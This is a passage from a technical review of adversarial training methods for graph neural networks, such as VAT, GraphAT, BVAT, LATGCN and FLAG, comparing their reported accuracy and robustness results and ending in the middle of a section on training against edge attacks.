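For edges, which an attacker can only flip completely, the approximation is doubtful from the start, as the toy example showed earlier.

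### Virtual adversarial training

The min-max objective needs the true class of every input, but only 5.2% of Cora's nodes have training labels. Virtual adversarial training (VAT), which Miyato and colleagues developed for other kinds of data, replaces the true class with the model's own prediction. Its penalty for an input x is

max_(‖r‖ ≤ ε) KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + r))

where p(y|x) is the predicted distribution over classes, held fixed, and r is the perturbation. The penalty is large if a small change to x can change the prediction a lot, whether or not the prediction was correct. It can be computed for every node, and *Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification* (2019) applied VAT to GCNs for this reason.

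The one-step attack fails here because the two distributions are identical at r = 0, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. For small r, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is its matrix of second derivatives at r = 0. The worst r points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue λ, and the penalty is approximately ½ε²λ. VAT uses power iteration to find this direction without computing H.

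1. Pick a random direction d.
2. Compute the gradient of the KL divergence at r = ξd, where ξ is a tiny number. The result is close to ξHd, which points more towards the worst direction than d does.
3. Rescale this gradient to length ε and use it as r, or repeat step 2 with it as the new direction.

In a two-class model that predicts p = sigmoid(w·x), the divergence is approximately ½p(1 - p)(w·r)². One iteration therefore gives the direction of w, and the penalty is ½p(1 - p)ε²‖w‖². This is about 25 times as large for a node on the decision boundary (p = 0.5) as for a node with p = 0.99, so VAT pushes the boundary away from the nodes, including unlabelled ones. If a node is firmly on the wrong side, however, VAT only helps to keep it there.

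### Perturbing a whole neighbourhood

In a GNN, the perturbations of a node's neighbours add to the node's own. This does not happen in an image classifier, which processes one image at a time, so perturbing one training image does not affect the output for another.

The toy node averages the features 0.2, 1.0 and -0.4 to get 0.267, which puts it in class A. Lowering any one feature by 0.3 lowers the average to 0.167, and the node stays in class A. Lowering all three by 0.3 lowers the average to -0.033, and the node moves to class B. With a plain average over k nodes, a shift of ε at one node moves the result by ε/k, while a shift of ε at every node moves it by ε regardless of k. A high degree therefore protects a node when the attacker controls a few of its neighbours, but not when the attacker controls them all.

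The success of a perturbation of size 0.3 depends just as much on whether the limit applies to each node or to the neighbourhood as a whole. If 0.3 is the Euclidean length of all three changes together, the worst case lowers each feature by 0.3/√3 = 0.173. The average then falls only to 0.093, and the target stays in class A.

### GraphAT

Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, designed a method called GraphAT around the assumption that linked nodes usually share a class. The perturbation at each node tries to make the node's prediction disagree with those of its neighbours, and training then penalises the disagreement. The loss is

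L_0 + β Σ_i Σ_(j in N(i)) d(f(x_i + r_i), f(x_j))

where L_0 is the usual loss on the labelled nodes, N(i) is the set of node i's neighbours, f gives the predicted class probabilities and d is a measure of divergence such as KL. A training step goes as follows.

1. Sample up to three neighbours for every node.
2. Compute the gradient g_i of the divergence between node i and its sampled neighbours with respect to x_i.
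3. Set r_i = ε g_i/‖g_i‖.
4. Run the model on the perturbed features, compare the results with the neighbours' unperturbed predictions, and update the weights.

One gradient step is enough here because a node and its neighbours rarely have identical predictions, so the gradient is nonzero, unlike in VAT. A second version, GraphVAT, adds the VAT penalty to the loss.

The abstract reports an average accuracy gain of 4.51% over a GCN. This is GraphVAT's relative gain, and its average gain in percentage points is 3.0. Feng and colleagues attribute all of the gain to adversarial training, which they call the only difference between the models, but they also switched off dropout in GraphAT to make training stable.

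The robustness test used features perturbed by the same procedure as in training, with ε = 0.01. On Citeseer, the GCN lost 21.1% of its accuracy (about 15 percentage points) and GraphAT lost 4.1% (about 3 points). On Cora, the GCN lost 6.6% and GraphAT lost 1.6%. GraphAT clearly learned to resist the kind of perturbation it was trained on. However, that perturbation is a single step that maximises disagreement with neighbours rather than classification errors, so a stronger feature attack might do much more damage. The experiment also did not perturb the edges.

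GraphAT might make a model more vulnerable to changed edges. If an attacker links a node to one from another class before training, the penalty pulls the two predictions together. The penalty has the same effect without an attacker on graphs where linked nodes often differ in class. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists GraphAT among the methods it compares, but the matching row of its results is labelled "VAT". That row gives 27.9% accuracy on Squirrel, against 50.7% for the plain GCN. On Penn94, a student friendship network with two classes, accuracy falls from 82.1% to 56.0%. If the row refers to GraphAT, the penalty explains both drops.

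### Batch virtual adversarial training

GraphAT perturbs every node at once, as does a direct application of VAT to a GCN. Deng, Dong and Zhu (2019), in *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, argue that this weakens the training. The worst perturbation for node u changes the features of every node within two steps of u, and the worst perturbations for nearby nodes change many of the same features. Their sum can exceed the limit for one node and be nearly harmless for another, because its neighbours' perturbations shift a shared feature in opposite directions.

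Deng and colleagues proposed two remedies. At each step, the sample-based version, S-BVAT, randomly picks a fixed number of nodes (for example, 100) that are too far apart to interfere with each other. In a two-layer GCN, the shortest path between any two of them must contain at least four other nodes. S-BVAT then applies ordinary VAT to the selected nodes.

The optimisation-based version, O-BVAT, keeps all N nodes but searches for one perturbation matrix R for the whole graph by maximising

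(1/N) Σ_u KL(p(y|X_u) ‖ p(y|X_u + R_u)) - γ‖R‖²

where X_u contains the features of all the nodes that affect u, R_u contains their perturbations, and ‖R‖² is the sum of the squared entries of R. The search takes ten steps. There is no fixed limit ε, only a price γ on the size of the changes.

The table compares accuracy in percent on unperturbed graphs. NELL is a knowledge graph with 210 classes.

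| Tested in | Training method | Cora | Citeseer | NELL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphAT paper | Ordinary GCN | 81.4 | 69.3 | 61.2 |
| GraphAT paper | VAT | 79.3 | 72.4 | 63.3 |
| GraphAT paper | GraphAT | 82.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| GraphAT paper | GraphVAT | 82.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 |
| BVAT paper | Ordinary GCN | 81.5 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| BVAT paper | Random noise | 82.3 | 71.4 | 65.9 |
| BVAT paper | VAT | 82.8 | 73.0 | 66.0 |
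| BVAT paper | S-BVAT | 83.4 | 73.1 | 66.0 |
| BVAT paper | O-BVAT | 83.6 | 74.0 | 67.1 |

The two papers report opposite results for plain VAT on Cora, with a drop of 2.1 points in one and a gain of 1.3 in the other. One known difference is that Deng and colleagues' loss includes a further term that rewards confident predictions, which could also account for part of BVAT's advantage over the ordinary GCN. Deng and colleagues describe the gains over the GCN and over random noise as large on all four of their datasets, but on NELL neither VAT nor S-BVAT improves on the GCN.

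The main text's evidence of robustness is the VAT penalty itself. Perturbations from S-BVAT changed the predictions of a model trained with S-BVAT less than they changed those of an ordinary GCN, and the same was true of O-BVAT. This confirms that training lowered the penalty it was designed to lower, but it doesn't measure accuracy under attack.

### LATGCN

Training on altered edges is expensive because the attacker has so many graphs to choose from. Jin and Zhang (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*, proposed a shortcut. The output of a GCN's first layer, H_1, already combines the features with the edges, so a perturbation of H_1 might stand in for a change to either. Their method, LATGCN, adds a matrix ζ to H_1, with each node's row limited to length ε, and penalises the largest resulting change in the second layer's output:

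R = max_ζ ‖S(H_1 + ζ)W_2 - S H_1 W_2‖² = max_ζ ‖S ζ W_2‖²

Here S is the degree-scaled adjacency matrix and W_2 is the second layer's weight matrix. H_1 cancels out, so R does not depend on the node features, the labels or the first layer's weights.

Jin and Zhang search for ζ with an iterative optimiser, which raises training time per epoch on Cora from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds. But the maximum has an exact formula. Let σ be the largest singular value of W_2, which is the largest factor by which W_2 can stretch a vector, and let s_i be the sum of row i of S.

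1. Multiplying a row of ζ by W_2 gives a vector no longer than εσ.
2. S has no negative entries, so row i of SζW_2 is no longer than s_i εσ.
3. All the rows reach this bound together if every row of ζ is the same vector, namely the one of length ε that W_2 stretches most.

Therefore

R = ε²σ² Σ_i s_i²

The sum over i is constant for a given training graph. With an exact search, LATGCN is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the largest singular value of one weight matrix, and the graph affects only the strength of the penalty. LATGCN is closely related to GCORN, which also limits how much the weights can amplify a perturbation.

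Training can also reduce the penalty R without changing any prediction. Doubling the first layer's weights doubles H_1, because ReLU(2v) = 2ReLU(v) for any vector v. Halving W_2 then restores every prediction but cuts R to a quarter of its original value. Goodfellow and colleagues observed this when they perturbed hidden layers with FGSM. In networks with unbounded hidden values, those values grew so large during training that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. Weight decay on the first layer counteracts this, and setting ε in proportion to the length of each hidden vector would prevent it.

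On clean graphs, LATGCN's accuracy was 0.9 points above the GCN's on Cora, 1.2 above on Citeseer and 0.2 below on PubMed. Jin and Zhang tested its robustness using Nettack evasion attacks on 100 test nodes, changing either edges alone or both edges and features. On Cora, Nettack succeeded noticeably less often against LATGCN than against the GCN at budgets of one to ten changes.

Nettack computes its changes on a simplified GCN, and Jin and Zhang's published procedure gives it only the graph, the target and the budget. They therefore tested LATGCN with transferred attacks, which overstated the robustness of most of the defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues retested. An adaptive attack on LATGCN would be easy to run, because the trained model is an ordinary two-layer GCN.

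### PerturbEmbedding

Yang and colleagues extended the idea in a method called PerturbEmbedding, which adds a perturbation to the hidden vectors at every layer. They argue that this covers perturbations of the features, edges and weights as special cases. For edges, the argument is that

(A + Δ_A)XW = AXW + Δ_A XW

so changing the adjacency matrix by Δ_A has the same effect on the layer's output as adding Δ_A XW to it.

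The experiments are narrower than the definition. Yang and colleagues perturbed only the first layer's output, as LATGCN does, in the GCN and in GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They perturbed every hidden layer only in LINKX, which processes the edges and the features in separate networks before combining them.

PerturbEmbedding has two versions. The random version adds noise of limited size to the hidden vectors and trains as usual. In the adversarial version, a second network, the generator, computes the perturbation from the hidden vectors. Training alternates between the two networks, with several GNN updates for each generator update. The objective requires the generator to raise the loss, although the printed algorithm writes both updates as gradient descent. Using a generator avoids a new gradient search for every perturbation, but one network producing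 perturbations for all nodes may miss the worst perturbation for a given node.

Across three models and seven datasets, the version with random perturbations had the higher clean accuracy in 11 of 21 cases and the adversarial version in 10. Choosing the perturbations adversarially therefore accounts for little of the gain on clean graphs. It could still matter under attack, as it did for Goodfellow and colleagues, whose networks trained with random noise had almost no protection.

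Yang and colleagues tested robustness by adding random edges to Citeseer and Chameleon, at rates up to 30%, and by running Metattack and PGD on three datasets at a 5% perturbation rate. They report that PerturbEmbedding did better than perturbing features, edges or weights when the added edges were random. They do not mention adapting the attacks to the defended models, so the results have the same weakness as LATGCN's.

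### Can a hidden perturbation stand in for an edge?

The equation above shows that every edge change corresponds to some change in a hidden layer. For a useful defence, the training perturbations must also be large enough to include the changes an attacker can cause, and they should not consist mainly of changes that no attacker can cause.

In the toy example, the node's average represents its hidden vector. Adding an edge to a node with feature -1.5 lowers the average by 0.442. For a node with the same average and 29 neighbours, the same edge lowers it by only 0.057. Training with ε = 0.1 would cover this attack on the well-connected node but not on the toy node. Training with ε = 0.45 would cover both, but the well-connected node would be trained to withstand a shift about eight times as large as this edge can produce. A limit that shrinks as a node's degree grows would fit edge changes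 better than a single ε for all nodes.

The direction of the perturbation is also unrealistic. In LATGCN's worst case, every node's hidden vector shifts by the same amount in the same direction. By contrast, an added edge mainly affects the two nodes it connects, and if they come from different classes, it pulls their vectors towards each other. Some perturbations are impossible on any graph, because H_1 + ζ can contain negative entries and ReLU never outputs a negative number.

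Another problem is that a two-layer GCN uses the edges twice. After an edge change turns S into S′ and H_1 into H_1′, the output is S′H_1′W_2, but LATGCN trains on only S(H_1 + ζ)W_2, with the original edges in the second layer. Even if ζ matched the change in H_1 perfectly, the second layer would still combine the false neighbour's hidden vector with those of the real neighbours. Perturbing every layer's output, as the definition of PerturbEmbedding specifies, could cover this second effect, but Yang and colleagues did not do so for the GCN or GAT.

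Hidden perturbations could still help indirectly. All the effects of an edge change pass through W_2, so limiting how far W_2 stretches vectors also limits the damage. But scaling all of W_2 down shrinks the margin in favour of the correct class by the same factor, so every prediction stays just as easy to flip. The model becomes more robust only if W_2's largest singular value falls faster than the margins. Jin and Zhang's results don't show whether this happened. Training directly on changed edges avoids the problem.

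### Latent adversarial training in language models

Jin and Zhang borrowed their idea from work on classifiers of text, which is discrete like a graph. Miyato and colleagues had perturbed the vectors that represent words, but they noted that a perturbed vector does not correspond to any word and proposed the method only as a regulariser. Latent adversarial training of large language models instead perturbs the hidden vectors of intermediate layers. It searches for a limited change to these vectors that makes the model produce a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite the change. Gradients can guide this search directly, which makes it easier than searching through possible prompts. The difficulty is the same as with edges. Some hidden changes may correspond to no prompt, and a real prompt may cause a change larger than the limit, so robustness to hidden perturbations has to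 be checked against actual prompts.

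## Effects on accuracy when nobody attacks

GraphAT, BVAT and LATGCN, the methods in the previous section, all raised accuracy on most unperturbed graphs, usually by a few points at best. Researchers who work on images tend to expect accuracy to fall, and *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a "wide belief" that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data. Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy because it discourages a model from relying on features that a small change can flip, and the effect depends on whether those features carry real information about the class.

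### A feature that is predictive but fragile

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that robustness and accuracy conflict. It presents a simple task in which a robust model has to give up some accuracy.

Two classes, A and B, are equally common. Each input has two features. The first matches the class 90% of the time, with +1 for A and -1 for B, and has the opposite sign otherwise. The second is always 0.05 for class A and -0.05 for class B. An attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.1.

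A model that uses the second feature is always right on clean data, but the attacker can make it always wrong by flipping that feature's sign, for example from 0.05 to -0.05. A model that uses only the first feature is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack. No model can achieve both perfect accuracy on clean data and 90% accuracy under attack. Among inputs with the same first feature, the attacker can make a member of either class look exactly like a member of the other, so a model that classifies both correctly on clean data gets both wrong under attack.

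TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes this trade-off explicit. Huang, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *On Generalization of Graph Autoencoders with Adversarial Training*, write its objective as

min_θ E[ L(f_θ(X), Y) + λ KL(P(Y|X′) ‖ P(Y|X)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. In the second, X′ is the permitted input whose predicted class probabilities differ most from those for X. The KL term is almost the same as the VAT penalty, with the two distributions swapped. The constant λ sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and stable predictions.

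To put numbers on this, let the fragile model compute sigmoid(60x_2) as the probability of class A, and the sturdy model sigmoid(2.2x_1).

| | Fragile model | Sturdy model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0% | 90% |
| Loss on clean inputs | 0.049 | 0.325 |
| KL term | 2.715 | 0.002 |

Of these two models, the fragile one has the lower TRADES loss only if λ is below about 0.10. At λ = 1, minimising the loss selects the sturdy one, whose clean accuracy is ten points lower.

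### When the fragile features are accidents

The second feature in the example is fragile but informative. With few labels, many other features only seem informative. Suppose a model has to separate two topics with 20 labelled papers each, and a word unrelated to either topic occurs in five of the 40 papers. The chance that all five papers share a topic is 4.7%, so out of 1,000 such words, about 47 will look like perfect markers of one topic. A model that relies on them fits its training data but does worse on new papers.

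If the attacker may shift every feature by a fixed amount, the adversarial penalty grows with the sum of the absolute weights, as the previous section showed for logistic regression. Spreading weight over dozens of rare words then incurs a larger penalty than putting it on a few common ones. Real topic words tend to occur in more of the labelled papers, so they are more likely to keep their weight. In this case adversarial training removes mistakes, and clean accuracy can rise.

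The perturbed inputs can be seen as a form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning*, describe augmented data as a regulariser that reduces overfitting. Flipping or cropping an image leaves its class unchanged, but most such simple alterations have no obvious counterpart for graphs. A small shift in the features is one of the few alterations that work on any graph.

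Huang and colleagues trained graph autoencoders with a KL term like that of TRADES, applied to the embeddings, and perturbed the features and the weights of existing edges in turn. On Cora, link-prediction AUC rose from 90.6 to 93.0 and clustering accuracy from 61.6% to 67.1%. On Citeseer, clustering accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.6%. On PubMed, AUC rose by only 0.4 points and clustering accuracy by 2.2 points. For comparison, ARGA's discriminator raised AUC on Cora by 1.4 points.

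Performance on Cora improved as λ grew from zero, but Huang and colleagues warn that too large a λ can hurt. Feature perturbations also helped up to a certain size and then became harmful, as one would expect if small perturbations mainly suppress accidental patterns and large ones also suppress real information. Scores fell slightly when the search for the worst perturbation took four steps instead of two. Huang and colleagues chose perturbation sizes for each dataset and task, while the baselines used default settings. They also didn't try random perturbations, so part of the gain may come from noise of any kind.

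### How FLAG works

Kong and colleagues designed Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs (FLAG) purely to raise clean accuracy. It perturbs the node features but not the edges.

1. Shift every feature by a random amount, drawn uniformly between -α and α.
2. Run the model on the shifted features. A single backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the shifts.
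3. Store 1/M of the weight gradient. Then move every shift by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has run M times, and update the weights with the stored gradients.

Kong and colleagues always use M = 3. FLAG has no explicit limit ε, but no feature can move further than Mα. The first of the three runs uses only the random shifts from step 1, so a third of each weight update comes from inputs with plain random noise.

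Ordinary PGD training discards the weight gradients from the intermediate runs and trains only on the final perturbation. FLAG uses all of these gradients, so the model trains on perturbations of several sizes. An earlier method, "free" adversarial training, also reuses them, but it updates the weights after every run, so each perturbation was computed for weights that have since changed. FLAG avoids this by updating the weights only after the last run. It also uses less memory than VAT-based methods such as BVAT because it has no separate loss on clean inputs.

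For node classification, FLAG can use a larger α for unlabelled nodes than for labelled ones. The reasoning is that a labelled node's prediction depends less on its neighbours' features than on its own, so the neighbours' features can be perturbed more. Kong and colleagues found this more useful on ogbn-products, where 8% of the nodes have training labels, than on ogbn-arxiv, where 54% do.

### What FLAG gained

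The table shows how many percentage points the test score changed when Kong and colleagues added FLAG to existing models. "Virtual" models have an extra node linked to all the others. Hits@20 and Hits@50 measure how many of the hidden edges rank near the top against a set of false edges.

| Task | Dataset and measure | Change with FLAG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes | ogbn-products, accuracy | GraphSAGE +0.66, GAT +2.31, DeeperGCN +0.95 |
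| Nodes | ogbn-arxiv, accuracy | GCN +0.30, GraphSAGE +0.70, GAT +0.06, DeeperGCN +0.22 |
| Nodes | ogbn-proteins, AUC | GCN -0.80, GraphSAGE -1.11, DeeperGCN +0.16 |
| Nodes | ogbn-mag, accuracy | R-GCN +0.59 |
| Links | ogbl-ddi, Hits@20 | GCN +14.34, GraphSAGE +9.41 |
| Links | ogbl-collab, Hits@50 | GCN +1.47, GraphSAGE +0.34 |
| Whole graphs | ogbg-molhiv, AUC | GCN +0.77, GCN-Virtual -0.54, GIN +0.96, GIN-Virtual +0.41, DeeperGCN +0.84 |
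| Whole graphs | ogbg-molpcba, average precision | GCN +0.96, GCN-Virtual +0.59, GIN +1.29, GIN-Virtual +1.31, DeeperGCN +0.61 |
| Whole graphs | ogbg-ppa, accuracy | GCN -0.01, GCN-Virtual +0.87, GIN +0.13, GIN-Virtual +2.08, DeeperGCN +0.40 |
| Whole graphs | ogbg-code, F1 | GCN +0.46, GCN-Virtual +0.53, GIN +0.78, GIN-Virtual +0.92 |

FLAG raised the score in 30 of 34 cases, so it clearly has an effect, but most of the gains are below one point. If each figure is an average over ten runs, none of the five changes on ogbg-molhiv exceeds two standard errors. The gains on ogbl-ddi are far larger and hard to attribute to chance, although scores there vary by about five points from run to run.

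FLAG did worst on ogbn-proteins, whose nodes have no features of their own. The GCN and GraphSAGE baselines use the average of each node's edge features instead, and both lost accuracy with FLAG. DeeperGCN uses the sum and gained slightly. On ogbn-products, FLAG improved GraphSAGE's accuracy with two methods of sampling the graph during training, but lowered it from 78.97% to 78.60% with a third, which splits the graph into clusters.

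The extra runs make training slower. Cutting the number of epochs brought FLAG's training time for GAT on ogbn-products down to 91 minutes, compared with 88 for the baseline. FLAG then reached 80.64% accuracy, keeping about half of its full gain.

Kong and colleagues suspect that FLAG works because node features are often discrete, such as words that are either present or absent. In one test on Cora, training with FGSM perturbations raised a GCN's accuracy on the original features but lowered it after they added enough Gaussian noise to make the features continuous. The noise also obscures part of the signal, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of making the features continuous. FLAG also helps on ogbn-arxiv, even though its features are averages of word vectors and therefore continuous. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory for the effect.

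FLAG also improved the accuracy of networks that ignore the edges, by 1.35 points on ogbn-products and 0.52 on ogbn-arxiv. At least part of its benefit therefore does not depend on graph structure.

### Would random noise do as well?

Kong and colleagues found that PGD gave smaller gains than FLAG on all three datasets they tried, although it used eight steps to search for damaging perturbations and FLAG used three. They attribute FLAG's advantage to its mix of perturbation sizes. If they are right, the variety of the perturbations matters more than how damaging they are. They compared FLAG with other adversarial methods but not with random noise alone, which would be the obvious control.

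There are two ways to run it. In a two-class model that predicts p = sigmoid(w·x), adding random noise with variance σ² to every feature raises the average loss by approximately

½ p(1 - p) σ² ‖w‖²

The VAT penalty for this model had the same form, with ε² in place of σ², so random noise has the same regularising effect when σ equals ε. But ε limits the length of the whole perturbation, whereas σ applies to each feature separately. With Cora's 1,433 features, noise with σ equal to ε is typically about 38 times as long as the VAT perturbation. Random noise of the same length as the VAT perturbation would have almost no effect, so comparing the two at equal length tests whether the adversarial direction matters. For clean accuracy, the important control is random noise with a freely tuned level, which tests whether the accuracy gain requires an adversary. Well-tuned weight decay also belongs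 in the comparison, because both formulas contain ‖w‖², the quantity it penalises.

Yang and colleagues come closest to running it. Besides the hidden perturbations described earlier, they perturbed the node features, at random or with a trained generator. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over the unperturbed model on seven datasets.

| Model | Random feature noise | Adversarial feature noise |
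| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| GAT | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| LINKX | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Random noise did better than adversarial perturbations in 14 of the 21 model-dataset combinations. The GCN had a higher average with adversarial perturbations, but almost entirely because of its results on Chameleon and Squirrel. Yang and colleagues also ran FLAG on a GCN. FLAG ran out of memory on one dataset, raised accuracy on four others and lowered it on two, for an average gain of 0.15 points. Random feature noise gained an average of 1.09 points on the same six datasets and did better than FLAG on five of them.

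This result weakens the case for making augmentation adversarial, but it isn't conclusive. Yang and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had little reason to tune FLAG carefully. Their generator may also find weaker perturbations than a gradient search would.

The number of labels may also matter. Yang and colleagues trained on 48% to 60% of the nodes, whereas Deng and colleagues used 20 labels per class in their comparison, where O-BVAT beat random noise by 1.3 points on Cora and 2.6 points on Citeseer. Choosing the perturbations adversarially may therefore be worthwhile when labels are scarce, which is also when the benefit should be largest according to the argument about accidental features.

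*A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses Gaussian noise as a defence and derives bounds that link the noise to robustness against changed edges and features. But it also cites a finding that noise at every layer can make a model's generalisation collapse.

### Tuned baselines in 2025 and 2026

FLAG's baselines came mostly from the public leaderboard of the Open Graph Benchmark. Kong and colleagues kept each model's original training settings and added FLAG, which has additional settings, such as α and the ratio between labelled and unlabelled nodes. A fair comparison would give the baselines the same amount of tuning as FLAG.

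The FLAG paper's own figures suggest how much ordinary regularisation can achieve. On ogbn-products, GAT scores 75.67% without dropout, 79.45% with it and 81.76% with both dropout and FLAG. FLAG therefore improves on dropout alone at the published dropout rate, but a better rate might have closed some of the gap. On ogbn-arxiv, batch normalisation, which rescales the hidden values during training, raised GraphSAGE's accuracy by 1.91 points, and FLAG then added 0.70.

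Later work gives more reason to worry about weak baselines. *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (2024) reassessed older GNNs for node classification and identified normalisation, dropout, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and depth as the settings to tune. *Can Classic GNNs Be Strong Baselines for Graph-level Tasks?* (2025) extended this to whole graphs. Removing normalisation lowered accuracy on ogbg-ppa by around 15% for three classic GNNs, whereas FLAG's effect on that dataset ranged from nothing to two points. Removing dropout lowered one model's score on another dataset by 20.4% in relative terms. *Rethinking Multi-Label Node Classification* (2026) finds that combining normalisation and residual connections is central to making classic GNNs competitive when a node can have several labels, and suggests that these models appear weak partly because they are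 poorly tuned.

These experiments concern tuning rather than adversarial perturbations, so FLAG might still slightly improve a well-tuned model. But its typical gain is small compared with the effect of ordinary settings. For higher clean accuracy, it makes sense to tune those settings first, then try random noise, which needs no gradient search.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, derive one for GCNs under attack. It concerns classifying whole graphs, such as molecules. With high probability,

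R_test ≤ R_train + O( √( [(B + ε)² l² h log(lh) Φ + log(ml/δ)] / (γ² m) ) )

R_test is the error rate on new graphs after the worst permitted change. R_train is the share of training graphs whose margin after the worst change is at most γ. The GCN has l layers of width at most h, and m is the number of training graphs. B limits the size of the feature matrix, measured by its largest singular value, and ε limits the perturbation in the same way. The bound fails with probability at most δ. Φ depends on the weight matrices W_i:

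Φ = Π_i ‖W_i‖² · Σ_i (‖W_i‖_F² / ‖W_i‖²)

Here ‖W_i‖ is the largest singular value of W_i, and ‖W_i‖_F² is the sum of its squared entries.

Setting ε = 0 in the square root gives Sun and Lin's bound for clean data. An attack with ε equal to a tenth of B therefore raises the bound on the gap by about 10%.

The gap between training error and error on new graphs also does not grow if the attacker replaces the edges arbitrarily. The proof uses only the fact that a GCN's degree-scaled adjacency matrix never increases the overall size of the features, whatever the edges are. A small gap does not mean that the model is accurate, because the training error can still be very high. The gap is tiny even when an attacker can make the model fail on nearly every training graph and nearly every new one.

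The theorem holds for any weights, however the model was trained, so it does not show that adversarial training improves clean accuracy. Under the theorem, such training could still help indirectly if it lowers Φ or increases the margins, but weight decay can lower Φ too.

The bound's assumptions also exclude most of the experiments above. The training graphs must be independent samples from one distribution, whereas the nodes of Cora all belong to a single graph. The bound is loose even where it applies. For a network with three layers of width 100, weight matrices with largest singular value 1 and ‖W_i‖_F² = 10, and a margin γ of a tenth of B, the square root falls below 1 only with more than about 15 million training graphs, ignoring the constant hidden in the O, while the ogbg-ppa dataset has 158,100 graphs.

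Abbahaddou analyses data augmentation for graph classification in general, using a different measure of model complexity. He finds that controlling the distance between the original and augmented representations is crucial. This favours small perturbations, which need not be adversarial.

### Clean accuracy as a ceiling

An attacker can always leave the graph unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. FLAG raises GAT's clean accuracy on ogbn-products from 79.45% to 81.76%, which raises this upper limit by 2.31 points. Kong and colleagues tested no attacks, so their results do not show whether robust accuracy rose or fell. The step sizes they compared on this dataset ran from 0.003 to 0.010, so when all nodes used the same step size, no feature moved by more than 0.03 during training. A model that withstood every shift of up to that size might still fail against a larger one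 or a single added edge.

A model's clean accuracy is always at least as high as its robust accuracy, but a model with higher robust accuracy than another can still have lower clean accuracy. In Hou and colleagues' tests, the network without edges was more accurate than the GCN at the largest budget for attacks on the whole test set, but 20 points less accurate when there were no attacks.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found a link between clean accuracy and robustness across models on Cora-ML, but it is a poor guide to any individual model. RGCN, for example, was slightly more accurate than the GCN before Hou and colleagues attacked single nodes, but the accuracy of both fell to zero under attack.

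## Training against added and removed edges

Adversarial training on edges uses the same min-max objective as training on features, but the permitted perturbations are sets of added and removed edges. *HC-Ref* (2023) presents the two kinds of training side by side and identifies discreteness as the difference. The inner search is harder for edges.

- An edge is either present or absent, so flipping it is always a large step, for which the gradient is a poor guide.
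- The number of node pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. On Cora this hardly matters, since there are slightly fewer pairs than feature entries. On ogbn-arxiv the pairs outnumber the feature entries by about 660 to one.
- One edge affects many predictions. In a two-layer GCN, a new edge between nodes u and v changes the outputs of u, v and all their neighbours, which is about ten nodes on Cora. Feature changes also spread, but under a per-node limit an attacker can shift every node at once. Edge changes have to compete for a shared budget.

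Jin and colleagues' review describes an early attempt that deleted random edges during training. This method adds no edges, so the model is never trained on a false edge like the one that flipped the toy node's prediction.

### The first training on optimised edge changes

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) replaces random deletion with an attack. The method gives every pair of nodes a flip probability and alternates two steps.

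1. With the weights fixed, take 20 PGD steps on the flip probabilities to raise the loss, bringing them back within the budget after each step.
2. With the probabilities fixed, update the weights to lower the loss on the altered graph.

The method enforces the budget by subtracting the same amount from every probability and setting negative results to zero. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and a budget of one edge, it subtracts 1/3, which gives about 0.57, 0.27, 0.17 and 0.

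As printed, the algorithm never converts these probabilities into whole edges during training. The GCN therefore learns from graphs in which a false edge might have a quarter of the weight of a real one, although an actual attack adds or removes whole edges.

The table gives the percentage of Cora's test nodes that the GCN misclassified. Xu and colleagues ran PGD directly on each trained model, so the attacks were not transferred from another model.

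| Training | No attack | 5% of edges attacked | 10% attacked | 15% attacked | 20% attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 18.1 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| Adversarial, 5% budget | 18.2 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| Adversarial, 10% budget | 19.0 | 23.9 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| Adversarial, 15% budget | 20.2 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 29.7 | 36.3 |
| Adversarial, 20% budget | 21.3 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 33.5 |

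Training at 5% lowered the error rate under a 5% attack by about six percentage points, with almost no loss of accuracy on the clean graph. On Citeseer, the same training lowered the error rate under that attack from 36.0% to 32.2%.

The protection can nearly disappear when an attack exceeds the training budget. Under a 10% attack, the model trained at 5% did only 0.6 points better than the undefended one. Increasing the attack from 5% to 10% raised its error rate by 10.1 points, compared with 4.8 for the undefended model. Training at 20% helped at every attack budget but raised the error rate on clean data by 3.2 points. Xu and colleagues recommend training at 10%.

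The two models compared probably also differ in size, not only in training method. Xu and colleagues doubled the hidden layer of the defended GCN from 16 to 32 units. The baseline probably kept 16, because its error rates match those in the paper's earlier attack experiments.

### A model that stores the clean graph

Xu and colleagues tested transductively, so the test nodes and their true edges were already in the training graph. Gosch and colleagues prove that perfect robustness to evasion attacks is trivial to achieve in this setting.

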